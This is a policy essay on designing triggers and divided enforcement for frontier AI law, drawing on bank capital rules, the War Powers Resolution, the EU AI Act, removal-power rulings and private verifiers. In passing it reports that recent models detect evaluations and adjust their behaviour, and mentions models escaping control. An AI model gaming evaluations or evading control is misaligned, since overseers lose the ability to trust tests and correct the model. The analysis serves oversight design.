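Capital was a late signal because it falls only when a bank recognises its losses, and a borrower may stop paying months before the bank writes off the loan. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, against 1% at healthy ones, and most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Of the banks that failed after setting off the capital trigger, nearly half failed within two quarters. The trigger could also miss a bank that still had capital but was running out of cash. In a GAO model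 that added earnings, bad loans and liquidity to capital, the 25 missed banks had an average failure risk of about 20% in early 2008, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

The mandatory rules took effect late, but regulators who could use their own judgement often failed to act at all, even when they had early information. More than 80% of the failed banks GAO checked had been on a regulator's watch list, typically for about 21 months before they failed. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or hit the capital trigger. Congress had also given them a more flexible power in 1991 to act on poor management and bad lending, but GAO had earlier found that they made limited use of it.

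GAO's comparison probably understates the trigger's effect, since it covers only banks that failed. Officials told GAO that banks held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and that the rules helped state regulators close banks despite pressure to wait. A trigger may therefore do most of its good when it never goes off, because people work to avoid it. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers instead of abandoning the system. Twelve years later, after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed, GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap Improving Bank Oversight* made much the same suggestion.

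In May 2008 one regulator also tampered with the measurement. An official at the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a large Californian lender, count $18 million received that month as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category on paper, two months before it failed. The Treasury's inspector general discovered the backdating because the category depended on a figure and a date that an outsider could check.

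### The War Powers clock in Libya

The trigger in the War Powers Resolution, which Congress enacted over President Nixon's veto in 1973, depends on the word "hostilities". A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. Sixty days after the report is submitted or due, the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has authorised the operation. The president may take up to 30 more days to withdraw them safely.

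President Obama reported the start of air strikes in Libya on 21 March 2011, so the 60-day limit under the War Powers Resolution expired on 20 May. Congress had not authorised the operation, but American aircraft kept bombing. In June the administration argued that the operation didn't amount to hostilities under the resolution. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that there were no American ground troops, no sustained exchanges of fire and little risk of escalation. The New York Times reported that Obama had rejected the contrary view of the Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Justice Department office that normally settles such questions. The campaign lasted until the end of October.

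Koh's reading had some support, since the resolution doesn't define hostilities and executive lawyers had told Congress in 1975 that the word meant units actively exchanging fire. But under his reading, an administration that bombs from a safe distance can fight for as long as it likes, which is hard to reconcile with a law meant to return such decisions to Congress.

No other institution would or could enforce the deadline. On 24 June the House refused to authorise the operation but also refused to cut off most of its funding. Ten members of Congress sued, and a judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. The president judged whether the deadline had been triggered and was also the person it would bind, so it mattered only as far as he accepted it.

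Both precedents had firm numbers, but regulators had far less room to reinterpret a capital ratio than officials had to reinterpret "hostilities". Banking rules define the ratio in detail and regulators apply it to thousands of banks every quarter, so bending it for one bank leaves a discrepancy, as the IndyMac case showed. "Hostilities" is easier to stretch because it is a general word that officials apply once every few years, to a single operation in a crisis. A new war powers law could start the clock on something countable, such as the first day an American aircraft fires a weapon. In AI law, "imminent" and "loss of control" are closer to "hostilities" than to a capital ratio.

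### Computing thresholds

Training compute looks more like a capital ratio. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵, above which it only presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk". That presumption brings duties to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

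Each law still relies on a human decision, but at a different point. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. A hostile Commission could use these powers to exempt one company's model and designate a rival's, but both decisions would have to follow the Act's criteria, and either company could go to court.

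The FRONTIER Act doesn't let officials grant exceptions, but it relies on developers to count their own computing. Neither the transparency report on each new model nor the yearly disclosure statement has to give the total. If a company decided that a model had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, an inattentive agency might never learn there was anything to check. The simplest fix would be to copy Biden's 2023 order and require developers to report large training runs, with reporting starting somewhat below the Act's threshold so that the agency also sees near misses.

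Counting the computing used to train a model requires judgement. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a definition has to answer, including whether the total covers computing used to generate artificial training data, whether the repeated part counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. The FRONTIER Act doesn't explicitly answer any of these. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on training and another 2 × 10²⁵ on having an older model write the training material, the new model is over the threshold only if both count, so the developer will prefer to count only the training.

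Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations tracks danger well. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could reason at length before answering, beat many larger models at programming but almost certainly used far fewer operations in training. Such models improve when they get more computing power while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Training compute therefore becomes a worse proxy for what drafters care about as developers find other ways to improve models.

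Some proposals would base the trigger on the company rather than the model, for example on its yearly spending on AI research. That should be harder for an unwilling implementer to disable, because accountants and tax authorities already examine a company's spending, and a firm can't easily hide billions of dollars from its investors. But a small firm could build a dangerous model cheaply and stay outside the law. The FRONTIER Act uses spending and revenue for its heavier duties, but they apply only to companies that have already started training a model above 10²⁶ operations. A developer could spend $5 billion a year, keep every model just below that threshold, and avoid those duties. Letting either measure trigger the basic reporting duties would close that gap, and if an official weakened one trigger, the other would still apply.

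### Verifier referrals and expert alerts

Two other triggers depend on an expert's conclusion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed IVOs that would assess the largest developers must refer a matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of determining that a model fails to keep risks acceptable in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan correctly calls this referral mandatory, but because the deadline runs from the IVO's own determination, an IVO that wants to avoid confrontation can delay the referral by continuing to study the problem.

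The required determination is also a matter of opinion. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the mitigation meets that standard.

The larger gap is that the automatic duty ends with the referral, which a careless secretary can ignore. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the IVO sends the matter to the secretary "for consideration" of an emergency order. The secretary has no deadline to reply and doesn't have to give reasons for doing nothing. The secretary's twice-yearly report to Congress must list orders and court cases, but not referrals that led to no action.

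State attorneys general are the only outsiders entitled to see these referrals, and they must opt in under regulations from the under secretary of commerce. The bill says the under secretary "may" write the procedures for opting in. A hostile under secretary could decline to write them and argue that no state had a valid way to opt in. Deleting the reference to regulations and letting a state opt in by letter would solve this.

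The EU's version relies on a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it is capable enough for the stricter duties. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then demand information, test the model and eventually restrict it, but the Act doesn't require it to do any of these. The process therefore depends on two human decisions, the panel's on whether to send an alert and the Commission's on how to respond. The panel may have little influence over a Commission that would rather not act, although the Commission would be embarrassed if the public learned that it had ignored a reasoned warning from experts it chose itself.

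Both systems would be harder to neglect if failing to respond had a consequence. For example, the secretary could be required to answer a referral in writing within five days, with a copy to Congress. If the secretary missed the deadline, the developer would have to restrict the dangerous feature to vetted users for a short period. Whether that is a good idea depends on how often the warnings are wrong.

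### The share of alarms that are real

When a danger is rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 5 in every 1,000 safety assessments involve a model that poses an imminent danger. Let *p* be this share, *s* the chance that the test catches a real danger, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags a safe model. The share of alarms that are real is *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

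| Test, over 1,000 assessments | Real alarms | False alarms | Dangers missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of dangers, wrongly flags 5% of safe models | 4.5 | 49.8 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Stricter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 41% |
| Two independent tests of the first kind, which must agree | 4.05 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 62% |

A test that is right about 95% of the time thus gives eleven false alarms for every real one. Making the test stricter removes most of the false alarms but triples the number of missed dangers. Adding a second test does better on both counts if its mistakes are independent of the first test's, but they may not be. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A model that can fool one test may well fool the other.

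Suppose that each alarm automatically restricts a model for a week, which costs the developer $70 million and is long enough to remove any real danger. The alternative is an official who dismisses every false alarm and acts on every real one, but takes a week to decide. With the single test, automatic restriction is worth its cost only if acting a week sooner prevents at least $770 million of expected harm for each real alarm. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and has a 5% chance of happening during that week, the expected harm is $500 million, so it is cheaper to wait for the official. With two tests, the threshold falls to about $43 million, and automatic restriction is clearly better.

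That official is unusually good, however. Suppose a careless one ignores 40% of real alarms, and half of the ignored dangers end in catastrophe. Waiting then costs about $2.3 billion for each real alarm, three times the loss that would justify automatic restriction under the single test. In this example, the risk that nobody will respond matters more than the few days gained by acting automatically. Drafters should let the implementer review the alarm first if they trust that person, and otherwise make the restriction automatic and accept many false alarms.

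False alarms also help a hostile official who can choose which alarms to act on, because each one is a respectable pretext for acting against a company the official dislikes. If every alarm triggers the same consequence, that company is treated no worse than its rivals. This protection fails if the official also controls the test.

The cost of what an alarm triggers matters as much as the quality of the test. If an alarm only obliges the developer to keep extra records and run a second test, at a cost of $1 million, it needs to prevent just $11 million of harm for each real danger to be worthwhile. It makes sense to attach cheap duties to early, unreliable signals and to save suspensions for confirmed ones. The FRONTIER Act partly does this in its incident reporting rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident that a developer must report within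 72 hours require no actual harm. For example, a developer must report a model that escapes its control even if the model does no damage.

The drafters of banking's capital trigger avoided false alarms too thoroughly, and the trigger usually went off too late to save the insurance fund from a loss. Only 30 of the 569 banks that set it off were open and off the trouble lists at the end of GAO's study. Some others might have recovered later, but hardly any of the alarms seem to have been about healthy banks.

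### Start dates for high-risk AI in Europe

Calendar dates are the simplest triggers because anyone can read them and nobody has to measure anything. The EU recently had to choose between fixed dates and dates that depend on an official's decision. Its AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, such as choosing job applicants, and Annex I lists them by product, such as medical devices. The Act originally set fixed start dates for both groups. But by late 2025, the bodies preparing technical standards were behind schedule, as were many governments that had to appoint national authorities.

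In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to start the duties only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support for compliance existed. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) quotes the draft article, which would apply the rules "following the adoption of a decision of the Commission". According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, companies would then have six months to prepare for the Annex III duties and twelve for the Annex I duties. The proposal also set latest start dates in case no decision came, which Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* describes as a way to prevent indefinite delay.

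Parliament and the national governments kept those final dates but dropped the decision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the same delays as the Commission's proposal, but the regulation follows a fixed timeline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates.

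| High-risk systems | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (listed uses) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The proposal's final dates would have prevented the Commission from blocking the duties forever by never issuing a decision. If the Commission had done nothing, the duties would have begun on those dates, which the legislators eventually chose. A decision could only have brought the duties forward. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* therefore warned that businesses would face a shifting deadline. If the Commission had confirmed in early January 2027 that the standards were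 ready, the Annex III duties would have begun that July, five months before the final date.

Certainty seems worth giving up those five months. A hostile Commission can't declare the standards adequate before they are, and companies can't save money by lobbying it to wait. But the conditional version was better than it may look, because its worst case under a careless implementer was the same as the adopted rule. A condition does little harm if it has a firm final date, but the FRONTIER Act's requirement that officials license an IVO before anyone has to hire one has no such date, so it gives the implementer a veto.

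Legislators can also move fixed dates. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun, and postponed them by 16 months. Both of the EU's legislative bodies had to agree to this, so it was not one official's decision. But the implementers had prepared late, which made the original date look unreasonable, and legislators responded by moving it. Drafters can reduce the pressure to postpone by writing a few simple duties that companies can follow before any standards exist, such as keeping records and naming a responsible person, and delaying only the more technical ones.

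### Triggers that companies write for themselves

Frontier developers have their own triggers, often called if-then commitments. A company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, or to stop if it can't. Anthropic published an early policy of this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Rost includes such promises among six existing arrangements for governing AI because they govern the most capable systems in practice, but describes their institutional design as the weakest of the six.

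That description seems fair, because the developer usually controls all five parts of the trigger: it chooses the test, runs it, sets the threshold, carries out the consequence and decides when the danger has passed. It can also rewrite any of these parts, and it has the strongest reason to do so just before the commitment becomes burdensome.

Anthropic has acted on such promises but has also weakened them. In May 2025, its policy led it to apply stricter security and misuse protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without any official's involvement, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Eight days before that release, the company had narrowed the standard so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, leaving that decision to its leaders.

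If one developer pauses while others carry on, the pause may do little to reduce the danger and may leave the most careless company in the lead. This is a serious argument for dropping a promise to pause alone, but it is a better argument for a duty that binds all developers together. OpenAI wrote a similar concern into its 2025 framework, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Such exceptions make each company's duty depend on its competitors' behaviour, so a single careless developer could release all the others from theirs.

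The FRONTIER Act would turn some of these promises into law without fixing the problem. Large developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking their own safety frameworks, but they could change a framework at any time. If the change is significant, the bill requires only that they publish a justification within 30 days after making it. A company that expected its next model to cross a threshold could raise the threshold first, release the model, and publish its justification afterwards.

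Developers need to be able to correct badly chosen thresholds, so freezing the frameworks would be a mistake. A better rule would let a developer tighten its framework immediately but require it to publish any loosening 90 days in advance, and would keep the old threshold in force for any model already in training. A company with a badly chosen threshold would have to keep it for one model, which could be expensive. The company could ask the under secretary for an earlier change, but that would let an official decide again, and the official might grant the request to a friend and refuse it to a critic.

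## Dividing the power among several bodies

Even a duty that starts automatically needs someone to enforce it, and a lone enforcer may be hostile or careless. Drafters can let any one of several bodies enforce a rule, which stops one hostile office from switching it off but makes the enforcement power easier to abuse. Or they can require several bodies to agree before anyone uses a power, which stops one hostile office from abusing it but lets that office block its legitimate use.

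### Any one enforcer, or all of them together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three bodies would ignore a real violation 30% of the time and back an abusive case against an innocent developer 10% of the time. The table compares the results if they decide independently with the results if they act together in half of all cases, for instance because one president controls them all.

| Arrangement | Violations ignored, independent bodies | Abusive cases, independent bodies | Violations ignored, linked bodies | Abusive cases, linked bodies |
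|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three may act | 3% | 27% | 16% | 19% |
| All three must agree | 66% | 0.1% | 48% | 5% |
| Two of three must agree | 22% | 3% | 26% | 6% |

A two-of-three vote does better than a single body on both counts, but only because each body here is right more often than wrong. If each independently ignored 60% of violations, the majority would ignore 65%.

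The more closely the bodies are linked, the closer any arrangement's failure rate comes to that of a single body. If a single body fails at rate *x*, independent bodies together fail at rate *y*, and the bodies act as one in a share *r* of cases, the combined rate is *rx* + (1 − *r*)*y*. When *r* reaches 1, the number of bodies makes no difference. Two independent enforcers would ignore 9% of violations, fewer than three linked ones. A drafter therefore gains more from one enforcer whom the president can't dismiss than from another federal office.

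With several enforcers, each may also do less because it expects another to act. In this example, though, each would have to ignore 67% of violations before three independent enforcers did worse than one.

It makes sense to let several bodies enforce a reporting duty, because wrongful enforcement costs a developer some legal fees. A wrongful suspension can ruin a product, so there is a stronger case for requiring a second body to agree, at least before officials renew a suspension.

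### Commissions whose members a president can dismiss

For ninety years, drafters who wanted a federal regulator outside the president's direct control could create an independent commission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, has five members with seven-year terms. The FTC's statute let the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Presidents still chose the chair and filled vacancies, so they gained influence over time, but they could not remove a member merely for voting against their wishes.

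President Trump began dismissing such officials in early 2025 without alleging misconduct. In May the Supreme Court let him keep Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, out of office while her case continued. The Washington Times (2025) reported Justice Elena Kagan's objection that no president since the 1950s had tried to remove such officials without legitimate cause.

Trump also fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for him on 29 June and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The majority considered all three functions to be executive power and held that the president must be free to remove the people who exercise it.

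Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The warning applies to any scheme that divides power. If a commission, a department and fifty states could all have acted on a danger and none did, voters will struggle to decide whom to blame.

On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire (Ballotpedia). *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as a narrow one about the government's failure to let Cook argue her case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court also upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI commission would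 have no such tradition to rely on.

The majority left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power. A body that only studied models and advised Congress might qualify for protection, but one that could force developers to submit to tests probably wouldn't.

Congress can still control how a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, so that the president's party needs support from the other side. The effect depends heavily on how the statute words the requirement. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to suspend a model, and the president fires the two members from the other party. The remaining three cannot suspend a model until the Senate confirms another member. If the statute instead requires 80% of the members in office, those three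 can act at once. A fixed number of votes prevents a president from gaining the suspension power by firing members, but it also lets the president disable the commission. That drawback is tolerable for suspensions but serious for routine enforcement.

The FRONTIER Act creates no commission and gives most of its regulatory powers to an under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints without a Senate vote. Requiring Senate confirmation would give someone outside the administration a say in the choice. But the Senate could then leave the post empty, so the bill would need to name a deputy to take over the duties.

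#### Whether insulated agencies last longer

Drafters insulated agencies partly to help them survive a change of government. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that the risk rose when an agency's opponents gained power. Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that only 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 had ended by 1973, but he acknowledged that the selection was biased.

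Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, compared agencies by their design and found that those insulated from the president lasted longer. Lewis saw this as a problem because, if the surviving agencies are the ones presidents can't direct, each new president inherits a government that is harder to manage.

British evidence partly supports this. Greasley and Hanretty (2015), in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, found that agencies meant to make the government's regulatory promises credible were less likely than others to close in any given year. A change of governing party didn't affect the risk of closure, so the danger Lewis found from political turnover may not apply everywhere.

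These studies can't show that insulation alone kept the agencies alive. Legislators work harder to protect an agency that has strong supporters, and those supporters would also defend it later. The agencies Lewis studied also operated when presidents mostly respected limits on dismissal. And an agency can survive without staying independent. The FTC still exists, but the president can now dismiss its members at will.

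### Private verifiers and the office that licenses them

Private bodies offer another way to get judgments from people the president didn't appoint. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a system of "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, an AI model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing methods already do.
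2. It licenses several private regulators, which compete to develop tests and safeguards that achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer must hire one of them and meet its requirements.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and suspends or withdraws the licence of any that falls short.

The nearest existing example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A federal commission must approve its rules. The Authority has no competitor, whereas Hadfield wants competition because nobody yet has reliable methods for testing AI, and inventing them will take a lot of private money.

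Dean Ball, who drew on Hadfield's work, cares more about keeping politics out of technical decisions. His June 2026 essay on the Fable dispute, *Leviathan Waking* (Hyperdimensional), argues that politics is suited to deciding what is fair. Anthropic had first planned to secretly worsen Fable's answers to questions about frontier AI research, and Ball thought people could condemn that without an audit. But judging how serious a jailbreak is requires expertise, and the officials who did so in June had little time, little technical background and a grudge against the company. A private body would have given them an assessment to work from, though they could still have ignored it.

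The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this model for the largest developers. Before licensing an IVO, the under secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The IVO must report on its client at least every six months and send the report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide unfavorable findings from the under secretary.

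#### Who licenses the licensors

The verifiers are less independent than they look, because the under secretary who can revoke their licences answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. The bill tells the under secretary to revoke a licence on any of several grounds, including a finding that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. In a field that changes every few months, a hostile under secretary could make that finding against any verifier that had embarrassed a company the under secretary favoured. The Administrative Procedure Act normally gives a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revocation, but it has an exception for public safety.

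The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives provides for expert panels to advise on licences. The power to revoke a licence would be harder to abuse if a panel had to agree to any revocation and the IVO could keep working during an appeal. These safeguards would also make it harder for a careless under secretary to remove a bad IVO, but developers could still switch to a better one.

The under secretary can also order extra assessments of a developer "at any time". The bill gives three purposes for them, including monitoring significant changes in risk, but doesn't limit how often the under secretary may order them. A hostile official could use them to wear down a critic. A yearly limit, with an exception after a serious incident, would reduce that risk.

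#### Whether verifiers would serve their clients

Critics of private regulation worry more about capture by industry. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and a strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many risky mortgage securities, and the banks selling those securities paid the agencies' fees.

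Hadfield replies that a verifier's market share falls to zero if it loses its licence, which limits how lenient it can be. Competitors would also have a reason to report its failings. Public regulators face campaign money, small budgets and the prospect of industry jobs too, and Hadfield thinks private ones are probably no more likely to give in to these pressures. But Hadfield accepts that the system depends "entirely" on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators.

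That is a serious weakness when the danger is rare. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Suppose a careful verifier keeps the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1% for each of ten models, while a lax one lets it reach 1%. The lax verifier would still have a 90% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe and a 60% chance of getting through five, and its record would look perfect until one happened. The government could learn more by giving each verifier some test models with hidden flaws and publishing how many of the flaws it finds.

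The bill adds to the problem by applying the IVO duty only to the very largest developers, so an IVO that lost one client could lose much of its income. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and an IVO that followed the under secretary's recommendations can't be guilty of that.

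Near-total immunity removes the courts as a check on lax verifiers and leaves the under secretary as the only check with any real power. GAO would report each year on the number and independence of verifiers, but it could only recommend changes. Some protection from liability is reasonable, because few organisations would risk bankruptcy to assess a model that might kill thousands. Letting victims recover a capped amount for gross negligence would restore the courts as a check without making verification uninsurable.

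### State law as a backup

A president can't dismiss a state attorney general, so states are among the most independent enforcers available to an American drafter. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, creates similar duties and an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a transparency bill for the largest models, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

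If federal officials stopped enforcing their own rules, states could still collect incident reports, compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and sue. States would have more trouble judging classified evidence or responding to an attack within hours.

State officials can also be hostile. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. With fifty attorneys general able to sue, at least one is likely to bring an abusive case.

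#### The case for one national rule

A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. A single federal office could also employ more experts than fifty state offices and see intelligence that states can't. During an emergency, a developer would do better to send one report to that office than a dozen to state officials who lack the expertise to understand it.

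LawAI agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, since most of it is interstate commerce. It also accepts that premature state rules could lock in bad choices, although it finds that the state laws in effect in late 2025 impose no significant burden. It objects to settling the division of power too early. Congress had decades of experience with airlines when it deregulated them in 1978 and barred state rules on rates, routes and services, and it still left in place state laws on airport zoning and damaged luggage. LawAI wants Congress to preempt state law only to the extent that federal policy covers the same issues.

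The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to that standard. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that section 9 limits preemption to the functions the Act takes over, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and apply general laws to developers. This preemption is much narrower than the ban on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025.

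Many state politicians oppose even limited preemption. More than 200 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the bill's June draft, as Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports. In a letter opposing an earlier proposal, California's attorney general argued that state laws often serve as models for federal ones. The FRONTIER Act is an example, since it uses terms such as "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident" that already appear in SB 53.

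#### What the states would lose and keep

Section 9 blocks only "new substantive obligations" on developers, so California could argue that duties already in force aren't new. The sponsors clearly meant otherwise, but the courts would have to decide while developers waited to learn which law applied.

SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures by a developer, not by its workers. That would be useful, since the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

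In return, the FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general who have opted in sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But these attorneys general all enforce the same rules, so if a hostile under secretary raised the computing threshold until the rules covered almost nobody, they would all lose their cases. Separate state laws would have kept their own thresholds.

The federal attorney general can also block the states by suing a developer. While that case is pending, no state may sue the same developer over the same violations, and any state case already under way stops. A stopped case can resume only if a court dismisses the federal case without deciding it. A hostile attorney general could therefore protect an ally by suing over every violation and letting the case drag on. If a judge entered a settlement as a binding judgment, it could end the states' claims permanently.

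The rule has a legitimate purpose, which is to spare developers from fighting the same case in dozens of courts. Drafters could keep it but let the states resume their cases after a year without a federal judgment, and give them the right to object to any settlement.

For the underlying rules, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 offers a better model of preemption because it lets states regulate a workplace hazard when no federal standard on that hazard is in effect. An AI statute could likewise suspend state transparency laws only while the corresponding federal duty was operating, as shown by facts such as whether the reporting channel was open. However, developers would have to stay ready to comply with state laws that might never take effect again.

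### Experts who work for Congress and the states

A legislature can't check an agency's technical claims if it gets all its technical advice from that agency or from lobbyists. Congress had its own source of advice in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. The essayist in Asterisk wants to revive it or build a modern equivalent, and notes that Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so about three years ago.

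The ruling in *Slaughter* strengthens the case for such an office. Experts who advise Congress don't need executive power, so Congress can employ them without giving the president a right to dismiss them. They couldn't order a developer to do anything, but they could tell legislators that an agency's safety test was useless or that the agency's stated reason for a suspension made no sense.

The old office closed after a change of majority, which shows that Congress can abandon its own experts too. In LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs and some nonpartisan experts. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. Each party would have advisers it trusted, and therefore a reason to keep the office open. The risk is that the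 two staffs would only supply rival technical arguments for positions their parties already held.

State attorneys general also need help, because most lack the staff to evaluate AI products. The Asterisk essay proposes that Congress fund a technical assistance network for state enforcers and courts, based at the FTC and open to all of them on neutral terms. The FTC already has technologists and works with the states, but since the Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, which came after the essay, a president can fire its commissioners. A network based there might therefore be weakest just when states had to replace federal enforcement. A body run jointly by the states, with several years of federal money paid in advance, would be safer.

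### Congressional consent to the government's own AI

O'Keefe's main proposal concerns AI that the executive branch itself uses. Soldiers and civil servants have a duty to obey the law and may face prosecution for breaking it, so they have reasons to resist an unlawful order. They could be replaced by AI systems that always obey.

Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of linked bodies. Suppose an unlawful plan needs 100 officials and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead and all respond alike, with the same 5% chance of refusing, the plan goes ahead 95% of the time. Real officials influence one another, so 0.6% is too low, but the gap would still be large.

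O'Keefe would have Congress list "Protected Use Cases", possibly including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The law would ban AI from these uses by default, with exceptions for narrow systems and for testing. To deploy any other AI system for these uses, the president would send Congress a detailed description of the system, its safeguards, its users and its test results. Congress could then negotiate changes and authorise that particular system.

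Congressional approval of a deployment would resemble the Senate's consent to senior appointments, but the hurdle would be higher because both houses would have to pass a bill and the president would have to sign it. O'Keefe relies on ordinary legislation because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't veto executive action without passing a law.

Such a requirement protects well against a hostile president but poorly against a careless Congress, whose inaction might delay a useful tool for finding fraud for years. O'Keefe accepts that concerns about gridlock are reasonable but thinks automating government would be disastrous without closer oversight. The argument for the requirement is strongest for a short list of uses in which a mistake could deprive people of their liberty. If Congress does not act on those uses, human officials keep doing the work they do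 now, which is a far milder result than halting an existing service.

Congressional consent offers less protection when one party controls both Congress and the White House. An approval would also outlast the president who obtained it, so the next president would inherit a surveillance system that Congress had approved for someone it trusted. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for especially risky systems, but it would be safer for every approval to expire soon after the next presidential inauguration.

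Enforcement would still depend partly on the executive. Officials who knowingly broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, but a hostile president's Justice Department wouldn't enforce them. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so the next administration could still prosecute an official who broke the ban late in a presidency, unless the president issued a pardon first.

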